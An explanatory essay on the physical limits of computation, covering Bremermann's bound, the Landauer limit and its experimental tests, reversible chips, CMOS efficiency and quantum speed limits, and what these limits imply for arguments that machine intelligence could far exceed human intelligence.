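# Physical limits of computation and how far machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence

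## The argument from physical limits to a large gap

The physical limits of computation are the limits that the laws of physics place on how many steps a machine can take, and how much information it can store, with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. They apply to laptops, data centres and human brains alike. Physicists and mathematicians were working on them by the early 1960s. Writers on artificial intelligence later used them as evidence that machines could come to think far better than people do. They call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

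How much more able than a human could a machine be, if only the laws of physics stood in its way? Those who answer "enormously" tend to rely on some version of this argument:

1. Physics allows far more computing than a human brain performs.
2. Someone could build that computing and power it.
3. More computing, or computing put to better use, yields more ability.
4. So the gap in ability could be as wide as the gap between humans and another species.

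The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the second half of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He writes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate the achievements of humans from those of other apes. He expects machines to bring far greater changes in computing resources and architecture, which will probably have even more profound consequences.

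Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Showing that physics allows more computation than a brain performs requires deriving a limit from known laws and estimating how much computing a brain does. The estimate is less certain than the limit. Showing that the hardware can be built requires evidence from engineering and economics, because physics permits many devices that nobody knows how to make or could afford to run.

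The link from computing to ability is an empirical question, and the least settled. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide AI forecasting into how much computing will be available and how that computing will translate into capabilities. They find the first part tractable and the second hard to answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems we would need to model to produce it. If that is right, the argument from physical limits fails even with the best hardware physics allows. The standard reply is that brains are physical systems and that a computer can in principle compute whatever a physical system does.

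The comparison with another species requires a scale that can rank chimpanzees, people and machines, and there is no generally accepted one.

Any of the four steps can fail even if the others hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, should give the whole argument only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the argument fails, the gap could still be large, but there would be one fewer reason to think so.

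### Operations, bits and speed

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as comparing two digits. Some operations involve more work than others, so researchers often count one particular kind, the floating-point operation, or FLOP. This is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in a computer, such as 3.14 × 2.72. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. A person doing one multiplication a minute by hand would need about 1.9 million years to do as many as a chip running at a trillion FLOP/s does in one second.

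A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One coin toss yields one bit, and three tosses, which have eight possible outcomes, yield three. Each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. A picture of 100 by 100 cells, each black or white, holds 10,000 bits, so there are about 10<sup>3000</sup> such pictures.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million, as between a millimetre and a kilometre. The measure suits this subject because the quantities are so uncertain. Some physical limits are stated in bits moved, while AI researchers count FLOP, and one FLOP on 32-bit numbers moves about a hundred bits in and out of the arithmetic circuit. A discrepancy of two orders of magnitude would ruin most engineering calculations, but it matters little when the gap is twenty or thirty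 orders of magnitude.

Serial speed is the number of steps per second that a machine can take when each step depends on the one before. Long division, as taught in schools, is serial because each digit of the answer needs the remainder left by the previous digit, so a roomful of clerks finishes no sooner than one clerk. A thousand clerks can, however, do a thousand separate divisions at the same time. A machine can therefore perform a very large number of operations per second in total and still have low serial speed.

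Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of a microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. He estimates that the brain cannot perform much more than a hundred sequential operations in under a second. It compensates by performing an immense number of operations in parallel.

A neuron firing and a transistor switching do different amounts of work, so the seven orders of magnitude between their speeds do not translate directly into faster thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to account for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They then suppose that reproducing the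 effect of one spike takes a thousand transistor switches in a row. This reduces the ratio to ten thousand, so a digital mind could still run human-style thought ten thousand times faster than a human.

The supplement adds that this is not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. The figure also leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares report no scientific consensus on how much work that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. The figure of ten thousand is best read as an illustration of how much room there is to increase serial speed, not as an estimate of how many chips such a mind would need.

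### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and physical limits bear on them very unequally. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

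Bostrom illustrates the effect of speed alone by imagining an emulated human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, in a passage from his book quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is sound, since four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted work. At a million times the biological rate, one working day would amount to about a thousand years of thought.

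Speed and numbers draw on the same budget. Suppose that one human-level mind, running at human speed, needs *c* operations per second, and that the total supply is *C*. Then the supply can run *N* copies at *s* times human speed, where

*N* × *s* = *C* / *c*.

If *c* were 10<sup>15</sup> and *C* were 10<sup>21</sup> (both figures are illustrative), the supply would run a million minds at human speed, or a hundred minds at ten thousand times human speed. Physics applies directly to these two forms because it can bound a quantity in each. Energy and matter limit *C*, and the maximum serial speed limits *s*.

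A million copies alone are not enough to make a collective superintelligence, because the term is defined by performance, which depends on how well the work can be divided. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

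Intelligence has no comparable measure of quality. According to the same notes, it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that growth which looks exponential on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one. Without an agreed scale, "a million times more intelligent" has no definite meaning, unlike "a million times more operations per second."

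Several authors deny that speed counts as intelligence at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to the abacus and the pocket calculator, which compute faster and more accurately than people without being more intelligent. Walsh, adapting an image from the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, replies to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. He adds that an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s was too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up.

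The chip example proves less than Yampolskiy needs. Extra speed would let a 286 recognise speech because a program for doing so already exists and merely runs too slowly on that chip. The dispute is over whether a dog's brain contains anything that would amount to chess, given enough time, and Yampolskiy concedes that this stays speculative without an experiment on a simulated dog. The dog example also weakens the case for speed superintelligence less than it seems to, since Bostrom's definition starts from a *human* intellect, which already plays chess and writes theses.

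Physical limits could still bear indirectly on the quality of machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's distinction between direct reach, the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do itself, and indirect reach, the tasks it can do by first building something else. A large population of fast human-level researchers might discover how to build a better kind of mind, and physical limits govern how large and how fast that population can be. They do not determine whether a better kind of mind is possible, or how hard it would be to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a similar omission in recent mathematical models of AI systems that improve AI. A common approach measures how efficiently the systems use computing, which determines how much labour they can supply. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says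 that an *intelligence* explosion still has to be modelled.

A large gap could also exist without much computing power behind it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* observes that an AI held to human speed by its hardware could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking. We could learn very little about a gap of that kind from the physical limits on computing.

### Where the argument came from

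Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. He reasoned that Einstein's *E* = *mc*² caps the energy available in a mass *m*, and that under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, distinguishing two energy levels separated by Δ*E* takes at least *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant. Together, these limits allow at most *mc*²/*h* bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>47</sup> for one gram, which Bremermann rounded up.

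Bremermann used the figure to argue that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving, which is nearly the opposite of how it was later used. Chess, by an estimate he took from Marvin Minsky, has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of moves. A computer as massive as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10<sup>93</sup> bits. This limit rules out exhaustive search, but programmers found other methods, and computers have since surpassed every human at chess while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

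Three years later, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that could far outdo "any man however clever" in every intellectual activity. The definition compares the machine only with humans and involves no physics. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

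Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of planet-sized computers in a 1999 essay on "Jupiter brains". In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used the fundamental constants to derive upper limits on speed and memory. Bostrom's 2014 book takes up both Good's theme and the physicists'. It lists the hardware advantages of digital minds and describes computer hardware as "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits".

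Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that machines could get near the physical limits in every respect in which human brains fall short of them. They also argue, without relying on a large gap, that small advantages in technology and planning have repeatedly let one human group dominate another. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, had brains that did not differ much from those of the people they conquered.

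### Bounds and forecasts

Bremermann's figure is a bound that no machine can exceed, and its truth does not depend on anyone building a computer. He noted himself that practical computers do not reach it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually by some date, and it can be proved wrong when that date passes. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records such predictions, quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, which counts against Good's timing but does not affect his definition of such a machine. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an early forecast of his, predicted superhuman AI within the first third of this century, a period that still has some years left.

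Genewein and colleagues make a more careful forecast. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10. This is the yearly growth factor for effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute by ten orders of magnitude. The calculation doesn't use any law of physics, and the growth could end long before it reaches a physical limit if investors lose patience.

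Public disagreement about superintelligence is mostly about forecasts. In *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, September 2026), the MIT professor Max Tegmark says that humanity is getting close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that today's systems are nowhere near humans' general capabilities. Both could hold these views and accept every physical limit on computation that physicists have derived.

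Arguments from physical limits go wrong when they treat a limit on computing as a limit on intelligence. Walsh grants that physics probably limits electronic machines much less than biology limits brains. But he suggests that intelligence may have other limits, which emerge from its own complexity, and he sees little reason why those must lie far beyond the human level. He also sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Yampolskiy replies that the physical and theoretical limits may be too remote for anyone to reach in practice. He may well be right about computing, but that would not answer Walsh, because the limit on operations per second could be thirty orders of magnitude away while the limit on what thinking can accomplish is much closer.

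## The energy cost of computation

Chip designers run into limits on heat long before they reach Bremermann's bound, which limits how fast a gram of matter can process information. A processor turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat. How much computing a power supply can support depends on how many operations the processor performs per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in one second). In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, whatever the design of the machine. Physicists now call this minimum the Landauer limit.

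### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Picture a memory that consists of one small particle and two wells with a barrier between them. A particle in the left well stands for 0, a particle in the right well stands for 1, and the surroundings have temperature *T*. Erasing the bit means getting the particle into the left well, wherever it was before. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the heat from the change in entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in:

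1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. A system with *W* equally likely states has entropy *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin). Here that is *k* ln 2.
2. After the erasure only one state is possible, and *k* ln 1 = 0. The memory's entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the memory and its surroundings together cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least *k* ln 2.
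4. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*. So *Q*/*T* ≥ *k* ln 2, and *Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, *kT* ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. One joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, so a machine at the limit running on one watt could erase some 43 billion gigabytes every second.

The derivation assumes that nothing else in the machine records the bit's starting value. If the machine holds a second copy of the bit, it can check the copy and move the particle only if the particle is in the right-hand well. The minimum then no longer applies, and reversible computing depends on this exception.

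The derivation also assumes that the erasure always works. If it succeeds only with probability *p*, the minimum drops to *kT* [ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]. A 95% success rate lowers the minimum from 0.69 *kT* to 0.49 *kT*, so an experiment with occasional failures could seem to beat the limit by a wide margin.

A colder computer can erase bits with less heat because the limit is proportional to temperature, but the electricity needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. Moving heat from a machine at temperature *T*<sub>c</sub> into a room at *T*<sub>h</sub> multiplies total energy use by at least *T*<sub>h</sub>/*T*<sub>c</sub>, which brings the minimum back to *kT*<sub>h</sub> ln 2 per bit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the minimum energy, at −269 °C. Even a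 perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need more. Cooling therefore removes much of the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

### Tests on single particles

For fifty years nobody could test Landauer's argument because the heat involved is so small. Bérut and his co-workers first did so in 2012, using a glass bead two micrometres across in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating a well at each point that could hold the bead. The bit was recorded by which well the bead was in. To erase it, the experimenters dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 *kT* to about 2.2 *kT*. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again.

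The heat from one bead is too small for a thermometer to register, so Bérut and colleagues recorded its position about 500 times a second and calculated the heat from the force on the bead and the distance it moved. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, the average was 0.72 *kT*, compared with Landauer's predicted minimum of 0.693 *kT*. Some single runs released less than this limit because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction. This doesn't contradict Landauer, whose limit applies to the average.

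Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, got closer to Landauer's limit and added a control. A computer located a particle 200 nanometres across with a camera every hundredth of a second and used electricity to apply the force it would have felt in a pair of wells. With a barrier of 13 *kT*, high enough to make the erasure complete, the work needed approached 0.71 *kT*, give or take 0.03. In the control, they lowered and raised the barrier in a similar way but never tilted the wells, so the particle ended up in either one at random and nothing was erased. The work then approached 0.05 *kT*, which showed that almost all the work in the first procedure was needed to reduce two possibilities to one.

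*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews tests on several other platforms, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) mentions one on a single atom. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that the particle experiments count only the energy that passes through the particle and leave out the work of changing the wells, which it estimates at several *kT* or more. Jun and colleagues also deliberately leave out the computer, camera and lighting, because Landauer's argument concerns the memory and its surroundings. But a 15-milliwatt laser emits 0.6 joules during a 40-second erasure, about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times the heat from the bead.

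The experiments are good evidence for Landauer's limit, but they aren't evidence that a complete device could work near it. If the objectors are right, the real minimum is several times higher. This hardly matters for the argument about machine intelligence, because present chips use millions of times more energy than the minimum.

### Why working chips use far more

A useful memory has to keep its bit, but thermal motion can push the system over the barrier between its two states and flip the bit. The chance of a jump falls exponentially with the barrier's height in units of *kT*. Bérut's bead jumped between wells about every 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 *kT*, and about every 3,000 seconds when it was just over 8 *kT*.

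A chip has many more chances to fail than a single transistor. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Suppose each transistor had one chance in e<sup>*E*/*kT*</sup> of flipping by accident at each tick, where *E* is the energy barrier. At 40 *kT* the chip would make about 600 errors a second. At 60 *kT* it would make one every nine days. A barrier of 60 *kT* is 87 times the Landauer limit, which is consistent with the one to two orders of magnitude that *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows for reliability.

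Losses can be low even when the energy barrier is high. Jun and his colleagues used a barrier of 13 *kT* and lost only 0.71 *kT*, because in a slow cycle most of the energy put in at one stage comes back at another. Ordinary chips dissipate that energy each time they switch.

Faster erasure also releases more heat. In Bérut's experiment the extra heat was about 8 *kT* divided by the duration in seconds, so a ten-second erasure released roughly twice the minimum. That figure is a poor guide to electronics because glass beads move slowly. Jun's result is easier to apply. The excess was about 1.4 *kT* when the erasure took as long as the particle needs to drift from one well to the other, and it shrank in proportion as the erasure took longer. The extra heat depends on the speed of the operation relative to the natural speed of the device. An electronic device can therefore be very fast by human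 standards and still release little extra heat, provided the voltages change slowly compared with its own response time, but in present chips they change abruptly.

Wires probably account for the largest share. A chip sends a 1 down a wire by charging the wire to a voltage *V*, and sends a 0 by letting the charge drain away. Each cycle of charging and draining turns *CV*² of energy into heat, where *C* is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. On-chip wires have about 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> farads of capacitance per metre. The H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, and charging that length to 0.7 volts and draining it uses 2.4 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. According to Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules, or 200 million times the limit, and fetching one from external memory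 takes nearly ten times as much.

Lower voltages would save a lot of energy, since the energy is proportional to the square of *V*. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts. But at that voltage the current through a transistor that is on is only about four times the current through one that is off, and the circuitry for catching the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Designers have made more progress in reducing leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. At the rates reported for an older type, 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts while idle. Fin-shaped transistors, which became popular in the 2010s, reduce that to about a hundredth of a watt.

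### Computing without erasing

Most of the logic in a computer destroys information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the input can't be recovered from it. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average.

A reversible gate's input can be recovered from its output. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, takes three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. It leaves *a* and *b* unchanged and flips *c* if both are 1. If *c* starts at 0, the third output is *a* AND *b*. Applying the gate again returns all three bits to their starting values. The Landauer limit doesn't apply to this step because no information is erased.

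A long calculation with reversible gates leaves many intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would release heat after all. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can avoid this by copying out the answer and then running the calculation in reverse until the intermediate results are gone. The machine takes about twice as many steps, but it needs to release heat only when it clears memory for the answer.

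In electronics, the saving comes from recovering the charge. Charging a wire of resistance *R* and capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* wastes about (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*² of energy if the voltage rises gradually over a time *t*, so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much. Engineers call this adiabatic operation. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information dissipated far less than *kT* ln 2.

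*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing adiabatic circuits, explains why reversible logic matters long before circuits approach the Landauer limit. The charge can flow back out only if the circuit has a path for it, and that path exists only if the circuit can reverse the step that put the charge there. An adiabatic circuit that erases a bit therefore loses the bit's full switching energy, which is thousands of times *kT* ln 2. Reversible circuits avoid this loss, but they are larger because they need extra lines, and they produce unneeded outputs and spend time reversing intermediate steps. The tool calculates whether the energy recovered by each circuit justifies these drawbacks.

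The bigger drawback is the loss of speed. *RENESIS* puts the tradeoff at roughly one for one, so halving a circuit's speed about halves the energy it uses per operation. Suppose *N* circuits share a fixed power supply *P* and each runs at speed *s*. If the energy per operation is proportional to *s*, then *P* is proportional to *Ns*², and the total number of operations per second, *Ns*, is proportional to √(*NP*). With four times as many circuits, the machine does twice as much computing on the same power, but each circuit runs at half the speed. Such a machine could run many more minds at once, but it would be worse at running one mind quickly.

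Errors limit how much energy a reversible machine can save. To correct an error, the machine has to record what went wrong, and it must eventually erase that record to make room for the next. If one step in a million fails, the record averages about 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> bits per step. Erasing it takes at least that fraction of *kT* ln 2, which would still leave the machine nearly 50,000 times below the Landauer limit per step. The checking circuits would also use energy, and nobody will know how much until someone builds a large reversible machine.

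Only small reversible chips exist. Vaire Computing, a London company, tested one called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire and built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, describes it as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings the energy back and forth like a pendulum.

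Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a rewrite of an EE Times report, states that the chip runs at 500 megahertz. It also states that a conventional design would have used 1.77 times as much energy to drive a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to run an adder. The adder's ratio means a saving of 29%, which fits the figure in Science News but is less than the company hoped for. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May 2025 that Vaire expected to halve the energy of many computations, a claim that no outsider had yet verified. The simulations that eeNews Europe described had also pointed to a 50% saving.

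Erik DeBenedictis, who runs a computing company in Albuquerque, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a practical reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because its circuits are slow and adding more of them to compensate raises the cost. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) mentions a theoretical gain of up to 4,000-fold and a plan for a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. According to t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), further demonstration chips were still to come as of September 2026.

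### How far present chips are from the limit

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, while AI researchers measure computation in FLOP. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) convert the limit into FLOP per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and produces one output, so it loses 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10 erasures per FLOP. The limit allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule, which is equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, roughly six and a half orders of magnitude below the limit.

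Forethought's figure of ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic for a machine that isn't reversible. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on *N*-bit numbers loses *N* bits in an ideal design made of reversible gates, and more realistically *N* log *N*. For 8-bit numbers, that is 8 to 24 bits. Forethought's figure is near the ideal end, which implies a circuit that undoes most of its intermediate steps. Using 24 instead of 10 would lower the ceiling by less than half an order of magnitude, to about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule.

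The H100's specifications allow a rough check of Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10<sup>13</sup> for present chips, which they don't derive. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule. If halving the precision cuts the energy per operation by a factor of two to four, the chip would perform 3 to 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> 8-bit operations per joule. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so three more years would bring it to between 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The figure of 10<sup>13</sup> is therefore plausible for a 2026 chip at 8-bit precision, but would be several times too high at 16 bits.

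Much of that gap is out of reach for chips of the present kind. Ho and his co-authors, all three at the research organisation Epoch, estimated how far CMOS can go, the technology behind practically all processors today. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into switching transistors and charging wires:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the heat from one switch, which they let range from 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-18</sup> joules. *N* is the number of transistors that switch, each charging one wire. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any moment, so *N* ranges from 30 to 3,000, with the higher values allowing for control circuitry. The capacitance per metre, *c*, could fall to a tenth of its present value. The wire length *L* ranges from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, depending on how small transistors can get, and the voltage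 *V* from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of precision, as the paper assumes, this equals 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The paper gives a 50% chance that improvement will stop by that point. One standard deviation either side of the mean runs from about 40 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

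I would expect the true figure to be lower for real workloads, if anything.

The wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit and leave out the longer connections to memory, which use more energy. Capacitance per metre has barely changed in fifteen years, yet the low end of its range assumes a tenfold drop. The estimate also excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes, processors that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, which could make computation more efficient than estimated.

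At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. Conventional engineering is still improving energy efficiency. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its predecessor from 2021. Ten successive gains of that size would multiply efficiency by about 200.

The estimates fit on one scale if all of them refer to 8-bit operations:

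| | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Multiple of present chips |
|---|---|---|
| Present chips (Davidson and colleagues) | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 |
| Central estimate of the CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 120 |
| Landauer limit at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3 million |

The CMOS limit comes out at 120 times here instead of 207 because the starting point is a more efficient chip than the H100.

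Chips still cost more than the electricity to run them. Ho and his co-authors put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000, and the power to run it for five years at about $3,000. But if chips keep getting cheaper and electricity doesn't, electricity will become the main expense, and operations per joule will then determine how much computing a budget can buy.

Getting from 10<sup>13</sup> to about 10<sup>15</sup> takes familiar engineering. The next four and a half orders of magnitude are also an engineering problem, but they would require replacing present technology with wires that don't waste their charge and switches that recover the energy of their barriers. The only physical limit is that erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, so a machine that erases fewer bits per operation can exceed even the last row of the table. Nobody has shown that such machines can be built at scale,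 and Ice River's 30% saving is less than a sixth of one order of magnitude.

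## Limits on speed, memory and signal delay

A reversible computer could in principle take each step without releasing heat, but it would still need time for the step, something physical to hold each bit, and signals to connect its parts. Present chips are six or seven orders of magnitude away from the Landauer limit on energy, but more than thirty away from the highest speed that physicists have derived for a kilogram of matter.

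### Energy and speed

To compute, a machine has to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the previous one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least *h*/4*E*. Here *h* is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have. A system can therefore make at most 4*E*/*h* such changes a second. The simplest case shows where the formula comes from:

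1. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several energy levels at once. Each level has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock. The hand of a level with energy *ε* turns *ε*/*h* times a second.
2. Combine two levels in equal parts, one at zero and one at 2*E*, so that the average is *E*. The first hand stands still and the second turns 2*E*/*h* times a second.
3. A measurement can tell the system apart from its starting state with certainty once the hands are half a turn further apart. Half a turn takes *h*/4*E*.

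No other combination with the same average energy reaches a distinguishable state sooner. Suppose the levels have energies *E<sub>n</sub>*, and let *x<sub>n</sub>* = 2π*E<sub>n</sub>t*/*h*. When the system reaches a distinguishable state, the averages of cos *x<sub>n</sub>* and sin *x<sub>n</sub>* over the levels are both zero. For any *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Averaging both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so *t* ≥ *h*/4*E*. Physicists already had a limit based on the spread of a system's energies, but the spread can be huge even when the average is modest, so that limit did not rule out unlimited speed at a fixed average energy.

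The rate 4*E*/*h* applies to a system that flips between two states. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, or about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps a second for each joule.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses the higher rate and counts a machine's entire mass as energy. One kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which allows 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Bremermann's formula, *c*²/*h*, gives 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for the same mass. He allowed a time of *h*/*E* per bit, which is a full turn of the phase at energy *E*. Lloyd's figure is four times higher because the two-level system above needs only half a turn and its upper level turns twice as fast. Bremermann also counted bits passing through channels inside the machine, whereas Lloyd counted elementary steps of logic.

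The machine's total number of operations per second does not depend on how it divides its energy among logic gates. If a hundred gates each have a hundredth of the energy, each runs at a hundredth of the speed of a single gate with all of it, a point Lloyd repeats in *Computational capacity of the universe*. With adiabatic circuits, however, spreading a fixed power supply over more circuits increases the total.

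Working computers fall far short of the limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes this to the millions of electrons that move in each electronic gate, and adds that biological information processing is also much slower than the limit. Quantum computers reach the limit, but only if *E* is the small energy of the interactions that operate their gates.

### Whether energy alone limits speed

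Landauer distrusted arguments of this type. He remarked that anyone can write *E* = *h*/*t* on a napkin, but "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Sandberg (1999) quotes the remark in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* just before setting out the speed limits.

The theorem limits how often a system can reach a distinguishable state. This limits computing speed only if every step of a computation requires such a change, and *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a machine whose steps don't. The machine has a clock register that records which step of the program it has reached. Jordan puts the register in a superposition spread across a large share of the program's steps, rather than at one definite step, so moving forward by one step barely changes the overall state. He adds idle steps at the beginning and end of the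 program so that the initial superposition contains no finished work and the final one consists mostly of finished work.

Such a machine passes through about three distinguishable states, however long the program is, so its steps per second per joule grow in proportion to the program's length, without limit. In one worked example, reading the result would give a finished answer at least 88% of the time.

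Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. Speed would still be limited if bits can be packed only so densely and signals can travel only so fast, and a limit on how strongly bits interact might also be enough. He leaves open whether his scheme could work despite noise and imperfect construction. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts his point that energy alone does not determine computing speed. But every step in an ordinary computer produces a distinguishable state, so the theorem still applies there. The objection matters little to the argument about machine intelligence, because it suggests that the ceiling may be higher than 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>.

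### How much information fits in a region

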